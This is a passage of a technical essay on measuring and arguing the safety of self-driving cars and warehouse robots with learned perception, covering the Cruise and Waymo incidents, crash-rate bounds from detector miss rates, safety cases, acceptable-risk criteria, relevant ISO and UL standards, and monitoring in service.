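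The relevant exposure for behaviour after a collision is the number of collisions, not miles driven. A fleet that had responded correctly to 50 collisions could still have a 6% chance of responding wrongly to the next. Developers can get more evidence by staging collisions with dummies in different positions, including low in front of the car, and recording how often the car stays still when it should. Wrongly moving is a much more serious error than wrongly staying put, because it can crush somebody, while staying put usually just blocks a lane. NHTSA identified this choice between pulling over and staying still as the defect in the recall that followed, which covered 950 vehicles.

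### Austin: passing school buses without a crash

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. During the 2025–26 school year, cameras on Austin school buses repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing them.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have long had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus, and drove on to get out of the way.

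Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour, so it added nothing to the crash rates. A score like NAVSIM's would not have penalised it either, because the car stays on the road, hits nothing and makes progress. Measuring how often the car waits at a stopped school bus until the signals are off would reveal the fault, and Waymo could have done this before release by replaying old encounters on the new software. Its monitoring of cars in service recorded the first known case on 22 September, and an increase in such events led engineers to the cause in October.

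Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. In a letter to the company, the Austin Independent School District counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars may not have received it yet. Later violations are stronger evidence. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January, and that its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall.

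At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident on 12 January in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Correcting the August software could not prevent the Waymo car from passing, because a person had supplied the wrong answer. To measure this risk, Waymo would need the error rate of its remote assistants on each kind of question.

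In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix was complete. The fix may still have had an effect. If the period after it was four times as long as the period before, most incidents would fall after it even if the weekly rate had dropped by 70%. NHTSA's announcement gives neither the incident counts nor the number of encounters. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera or a witness.

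Waymo and its critics also disagree about whether its cars handle school buses better than people do. Waymo told CBS News, for *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that it was confident its cars were superior. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes in the Austin district, apparently per year. If half of those happened between August and late January, Waymo's two dozen were about 0.7% of the passes in that period. Its cars were therefore better than average only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Waymo's public figure of "thousands" of school bus encounters a week across the country is too vague to show whether they did.

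### Faults between working components

The Uber car reported no sensor or system failures, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise taxi. At Waymo, the feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until the prediction software changed. In all three cases, one component passed on a wrong description of the situation, and the next acted on it as designed.

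Separate tests of each component can easily miss such faults. A path predictor tested on correctly labelled objects never receives a label that changes several times a second. Engineers can instead feed realistic errors into one component and measure what the whole robot does. For a warehouse vehicle, they might make the detector alternate between "person" and "trolley" as a worker pushes a trolley across the aisle, and check whether the vehicle still stops in time. The errors need to last as long as real ones do. For more than four seconds, Uber's software failed to predict the pedestrian's path, and a test that corrupted single frames would not have reproduced that failure.

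The test should also continue after the first failure. If the warehouse vehicle touches something, its software has to choose between staying still, backing away and continuing, and the right choice depends on whether it touched a pallet or a kneeling worker. Rule violations should be measured separately, because a vehicle may cross a marked walkway without waiting hundreds of times before anyone is in its path.

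### From a case to a failure rate

A single case can disprove a claim that something never happens, and engineers can learn from it how the failure works, but it provides very little information about how often the failure occurs. If treated as an ordinary count, one pedestrian injury in five million miles is consistent with any rate from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million miles, a more than 200-fold range. Even that range assumes the crash was a random draw from the record, but people looked up the mileage because the crash had happened.

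Severity and publicity largely determine which incidents are investigated. The Tempe crash killed someone, and the San Francisco crash was the most severe in Cruise's history. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a media report of one incident, according to its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency judged that earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Austin's buses had cameras that could record further cases. A district without cameras could have just as many violations and report none, so the distribution of known incidents partly reflects where people were looking.

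Investigators also depend on what companies disclose. On the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman, according to the Quinn Emanuel report. Cruise did not point out the dragging in its first meetings with regulators. It tried to show them the full video, but connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. The video it showed journalists ended before the taxi hit her. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators, but anyone who classified the crash from the company's first public account would have missed the dragging, which was the taxi's most important fault.

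The result of comparing a self-driving car with a human driver depends on when the comparison starts. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's account, reported by Blad, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while the company's model predicted that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison assumes that the human would have approached at the same speed as the car. With the same braking distance, a car approaching at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her. A careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have been going that slowly. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time.

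## Combining measurements in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Its main claim concerns the whole robot, but much of the evidence concerns single components, and many safety cases do not explain how the two are connected. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offers two sample claims. One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence, and the other is that its detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that the templates do not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

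### From a crash rate to a miss rate

Salay and colleagues fill this gap by adding up the hazards that perception errors can cause. For each hazard they multiply three factors:

probability of a crash = exposure × error rate × crash rate

- Exposure is how often the robot is in a situation where a perception error could cause a crash.
- The error rate is the probability that the detector then makes a dangerous sequence of errors.
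- The crash rate is the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash.

A remainder covers hazards that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating it from a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes, which leaves 0.6%. But that catalogue describes crashes by human drivers, so it may omit crashes that only software would cause.

Their worked example is the stopped car described earlier, where 14 missed frames are enough to cause a crash. The detector, PointPillars, finds objects in laser scans, and the test frames come from KITTI. An approach to a stopped car lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames.

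| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses, using the upper limit | 0.001% | 0.2% |

The chance is about 1 in 10,000 per approach, weighted by how common crowded scenes are. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and that 14 misses always cause a crash. Their final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

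The bound amounts to one crash every 5,000 km, or about 320 per million miles, nearly a hundred times the rate at which US police record crashed vehicles. It looks tiny because it is a probability per frame, and the car processes ten frames a second.

Much of this comes from cautious assumptions and a shortage of data. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, but these scenes contribute 89% of the bound because 67 frames leave a wide margin of error. Using the measured miss rates instead of the upper limits makes the result about 170 times lower. However, the margin for crowded scenes should be even wider, because Salay and colleagues used a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact interval reaches 15% instead of 11%, which alone makes the final bound about 16 times higher.

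The assumption of independent misses matters even more, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars. If one in every 1,000 stopped cars is a car the detector never recognises, the chance of a crash per approach is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound. The 1,479 uncrowded test frames would contain only one or two such cars, so the measured miss rate would hardly change.

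The calculation is therefore a poor estimate of the crash rate, but it helps engineers choose what to test next, in this case crowded scenes and unusual vehicles. After retraining, they only have to remeasure the frame-level miss rates and recalculate the rest.

### Confidence in the test results

The miss rates in this calculation come from test sets, so the safety case also has to explain why anyone should trust those sets. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write the reasoning behind a test result as an implication:

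E(s) > target ⇒ ρ(G) > required performance

Here E(s) is the score on a test sample s, and ρ(G) is the probability that the model meets its safety guarantee G on any input within its stated operating assumptions. A high score supports the guarantee only if four further claims hold:

- The sample can reveal the faults that would break the guarantee.
- The sample represents the conditions in which the robot will operate.
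- The score is correlated with the performance that matters.
- The result extends to the whole domain, including causes of failure that nobody has identified.

A conventional test set only partly supports these claims. Burton and colleagues note that it probably has the same biases as the training data, and that even a representative sample may contain few rare, critical cases. A large random sample can therefore support the second claim but not the first.

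They illustrate this with a small network trained to recognise pedestrians. They identified ten internal channels that responded mainly to the lower body, then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in a set of 383 images. The channels responded to 80% to 85% of the pedestrians before they were covered, but to only 5% to 25% afterwards. They argue that counting misses alone would not have revealed this reliance on legs.

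The experiment does not show that the reliance on legs is dangerous. A channel that responds to legs should stop responding when they are hidden, and the network still recognised a woman in one of the covered images. A safety case would need the network's recall for people whose legs are hidden, such as a worker standing behind a pallet. The channel analysis is useful mainly because engineers can learn from it that they need to collect images of people in such positions.

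Burton and colleagues also require support for claims outside the test itself, including the claim that the performance target is strict enough for the whole system. Justifying that target is often the weakest step. Earlier researchers turned "the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing" into requirements such as locating pedestrians to within 50 cm. Salay and colleagues find this example compelling, but the example provides no general method for deriving such a figure.

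### Dividing a limit between a detector and a scanner

Setting a component target takes simple arithmetic when two sensors protect the same person. Suppose a warehouse robot must cause harmful contact less than once in a million hours and meets 10 people an hour. That limit allows less than one harmful contact per 10 million encounters. A learned detector looks for people, and a backup laser scanner stops the robot if the detector misses someone. The scanner fails once in 1,000 encounters.

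If the detector and scanner fail independently, the detector's permitted miss rate is one encounter in 10,000, because 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 is one in 10 million. But some conditions, such as fog or a person lying on the floor, could cause both to fail. If s is the share of the detector's misses in which the scanner also fails, the permitted miss rate is 10⁻⁷ / s. The last two columns use the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence.

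| Share of misses that also defeat the scanner | Permitted miss rate | Encounters to test without a miss | Hours at 10 people an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 100% (scanner adds nothing) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 million |

One robot running day and night could complete the first test in about four months, but the third would take it 34 years. A scanner that catches 90% of the detector's misses is still very useful, but the detector has to be a hundred times better than it would need to be if the two failed independently.

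The share in the first column also needs evidence, and ordinary operation provides it very slowly. To show that failures are close to independent, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 detector misses, all caught by the scanner. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, that takes 30 million encounters. Showing a share of at most 10% takes only about 30 such misses, but a detector that just meets its target in that row misses once in a million encounters, so this also takes 30 million. Testing the whole robot for harmful contact would take just as long, so splitting the claim saves no testing unless the evidence about shared failures comes from another source.

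The system's design is one source of evidence. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton recommends combining different kinds of sensor, such as radar and cameras, and using both learned and conventional algorithms. He adds that engineers must understand the limits of each sensor and algorithm well enough to argue that another compensates for them.

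Engineers can also provoke misses, for example with dark clothing, steam or people lying behind a pallet, and record how often the scanner catches them. Collecting thirty misses this way takes days instead of centuries. The staged misses support the 10% figure only if they resemble those that occur in service, and people tend to stage situations they have already thought of.

When two bounds each have 95% confidence, the combined result is guaranteed only 90%. Each test therefore needs 97.5% confidence to give 95% overall, which raises the required number of encounters from 30,000 to 37,000. The one-in-a-million limit also has to cover every other source of harm, including worn brakes and falling loads. If people detection gets half of the limit, the permitted miss rate halves and the required number of encounters doubles. A person the robot fails to detect might still step aside before it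 reaches them, but engineers can take credit for this only with evidence of how often people do so.

### Criteria for acceptable risk

The calculation took one harmful contact in a million hours as given. A developer or regulator has to choose that number, which determines what the safety case has to prove.

An absolute limit requires no comparison with people, so it can be used when nobody has recorded how often they cause the same harm. However, how strict it seems depends on whether the risk is counted per worker or per site. At one harmful contact per million robot-hours, a worker who spends 2,000 hours a year as the only person near one robot has about an 8% chance of a harmful contact over 40 years. A site with 200 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, would average 1.2 such contacts a year. An absolute limit can also do harm by excluding a robot that is safer than human operators.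 If human-driven forklifts injure five people per million hours, a robot that injures two would fail this limit even though it would prevent three injuries per million hours.

The alternative is to require a robot to be safer than people on average, which the car industry calls a positive risk balance. This criterion would allow the robot in the forklift example. But the result depends on the benchmark, as the dispute over including drunk drivers in Waymo's comparison showed, and an average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human-driven vehicles injure nine walking workers and one kneeling worker per 10 million hours, while robots injure two walking workers and four kneeling workers. The robots cause 40% fewer injuries overall but injure four times as many kneeling workers. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question that comparing averages can't settle.

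Regulators could therefore add conditions for particular groups or hazards, such as no increase in risk for wheelchair users, or no movement after hitting a person. These conditions address failures that don't show up in averages, including the Cruise taxi's second movement, but they require more testing. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, collecting 30,000 such encounters in ordinary service takes 30 million encounters in total. Comparing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a robot that is no worse for anyone has a 64% chance of appearing worse for at least one group. A strict rule for every group could also delay a robot that would reduce injuries overall.

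British safety law requires duty holders to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Developers must therefore keep adding protection while the benefit justifies the cost, even after they have met a numerical limit. This requirement is too weak on its own, because the best detector that anyone can reasonably build may still miss too many people.

These criteria work better together. Evaluators can use fleet data to judge the total rate against an absolute or human benchmark, and staged tests to cover the groups and hazards too rare to measure in fleet data.

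### What current standards ask of metrics

Few standards settle these questions. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, deals most directly with safety cases. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It includes metrics, but UL says it sets neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk. A developer could therefore follow the standard carefully and still choose a limit that the public would reject.

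ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is one of two ISO documents that apply to road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the specification or performance of a function is inadequate. The Uber crash in Tempe is an example, since the car reported no faults. The standard provides a general framework for arguing that no unreasonable risk remains. The 2022 edition is current, but a new edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

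The other document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, first published in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The document has sections on designing metrics and thresholds, on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and on evaluating the safety-related performance of an AI system.

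ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, sets numerical limits. ISO revised both parts in 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers complete robot applications and work cells. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, Part 2 gives each safety function a default level of reliability, which the designer can replace after a more comprehensive risk assessment. The default for a protective stop is performance level d or safety integrity level 2, which are established grades of reliability, and the default for an emergency stop is one grade lower.

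*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the control-systems manufacturer KEBA, describes the options for the minimum requirement. One is performance level d with a specified redundant architecture, and another is integrity level 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The choice can determine whether evidence is sufficient. Thumm and colleagues calculated a bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ for their arm, which is just within the usual limit for level d but more than twice the limit for the second option.

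These limits apply to functions such as stopping the robot, so a policy's task success rate does not help to meet them. A stop function that responds to every signal still protects nobody if the detector never sends one. If a learned detector provides the signal, the calculation has to include the detector's misses, as Thumm and colleagues' calculation did.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A hospital delivery robot or a household humanoid therefore needs other standards, even if it has the same arm and detector as a factory robot.

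The AMLAS method, from the University of York, gives more detailed help with the learned component. Version 1 of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* appeared in February 2021. It covers six stages, from defining the component's role and safety requirements to data, training, verification and deployment, and provides a pattern for the argument at each stage. It is guidance, not a certification standard, and developers still have to derive the target miss rate from an analysis of the whole robot.

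### Gaps in the evidence and errors in the argument

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that general performance metrics are usually not enough to evaluate safety, and called for metrics specific to tasks and operating scenarios. They found little guidance in research, standards or engineering practice on evaluating learned components once they are part of a larger system or in service.

They also judged that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because they handle rare cases poorly. They proposed dividing the operating domain into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each, and collecting enough data to reach it. Errors in a scenario where people could die would need to be much rarer than errors in a harmless one. A separate team would collect the test data.

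The committee suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, and treats agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence than the committee implies, because teams with similar training could overlook the same hazard, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

More testing before release cannot remove every gap. Engineers can test whether a detector recognises unfamiliar objects by withholding some known objects from training, but the result holds only if the withheld objects resemble the ones the robot will meet later. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment. Mathematical proof is not yet a substitute, because researchers have benchmarked verification tools on small image collections, and the National Academies committee considers those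 tools orders of magnitude short of what modern perception models require.

A safety case can also be wrong because the people who write it already believe the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed serious design flaws, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Developers who have watched their robot work well for months can make the same mistake.

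Bloomfield and colleagues try to counter it with "defeaters", specific doubts that would undermine a claim if they were true. For the claim that the scanner catches 90% of the detector's misses, one defeater might be that low black trolleys are invisible to both sensors. The developer then has to test the sensors on such trolleys, change the design or weaken the claim. Defeaters give reviewers something definite to look for, but reviewers can only raise doubts that occur to them.

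Small doubts matter because a safety case depends on many claims. If an argument needs 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 36%. A possible mistake in the argument can also add more risk than the safety case calculated. Suppose a safety case concludes that a robot harms someone less than once in a million hours, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and the true rate is once in 1,000 hours. That possibility adds 1% × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000 hours, to the expected rate. This is ten times the calculated limit, and further testing of the detector reduces it only if the tests could expose the mistake.

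Researchers cannot easily measure directly how often safety cases for learned robots contain such mistakes. They would have to compare many safety cases with the harm that the robots later caused, and checking a claim of less than one harmful contact in a million hours takes millions of hours. Salay and colleagues' example still shows how fragile a single argument can be, because replacing one approximation changed the result 16-fold.

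### Monitoring after release

Burton argues in the University of York article that no safety argument can be perfect at design time, so developers have to monitor the robot in service for unknown weaknesses and wrong assumptions. A safety performance indicator is a measurement that tests a claim in the safety case during operation. If it crosses its threshold, the claim no longer has adequate support, even if nobody has been hurt.

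Suppose a site releases 200 of the warehouse robots with the claim that 10% of the detector's misses also defeat the scanner. They meet a million people a month, which suggests these indicators:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Result that would contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The robot meets 10 people an hour | People met per robot-hour | A stable average of 30 |
| The detector misses at most 1 encounter in a million | Misses per encounter | 4 misses in the first million encounters |
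| 10% of its misses also defeat the scanner | Share of misses that the scanner also missed | 4 of the first 12 misses |
| Harmful contact occurs less than once in a million hours | Harmful contacts per hour | 2 contacts in the first 100,000 hours |

The first indicator can invalidate the safety case within days. If the robots meet 30 people an hour, the rate of harmful contact can be three times the limit even though every sensor works as specified. Thumm and colleagues' bound has a similar weakness because it depends on how long a person is in the arm's path each hour. An employer could easily check that time.

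The next two indicators would also give earlier warning than injuries. If the detector only just met its target, there would be a 2% chance that it missed four or more times in a million encounters. If the scanner really did fail in 10% of the detector's misses, there would be about a 3% chance that it failed in four or more of 12. At the permitted rate, those robots would cause 0.1 harmful contacts a month, so the injury count would probably stay at zero for months even if the true rate were several times too high.

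Detector misses are difficult to count, however, because the detector does not log the people it misses. If the scanner stops the robot for a person the detector missed, the stop reveals the miss. If both sensors fail and the person steps aside, the robot's log looks the same as it would for an empty aisle. The operator therefore needs an independent record of at least a sample of encounters, such as from fixed cameras or tags that workers wear, because the third indicator would otherwise always look perfect.

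If the operator tests a claim every month at the usual 5% level, a robot that only just satisfies it could have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The operator therefore needs a sequential test like those used to compare robot policies. A lenient threshold is not a good solution, because the robots keep working while evidence that the claim is false accumulates.

Once an indicator contradicts a claim, the operator can slow the robots, keep them out of busy aisles or withdraw them while engineers investigate. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining and reapproving the AI system. Retraining alone does not restore the claim, because the new model needs its own evidence.

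Operators can also use monitoring to widen a safety claim gradually. Burton suggests giving the learned function more responsibility for safety as the evidence for it improves. The warehouse robots could begin in aisles where they meet one person an hour instead of ten. With a 10% share of common failures, the detector could then miss one encounter in 100,000 and still meet the limit. A run of 300,000 encounters without a miss would support that rate. The operator would let the robots into the busier aisles only after the detector had shown the miss rate required there, one in a million encounters.
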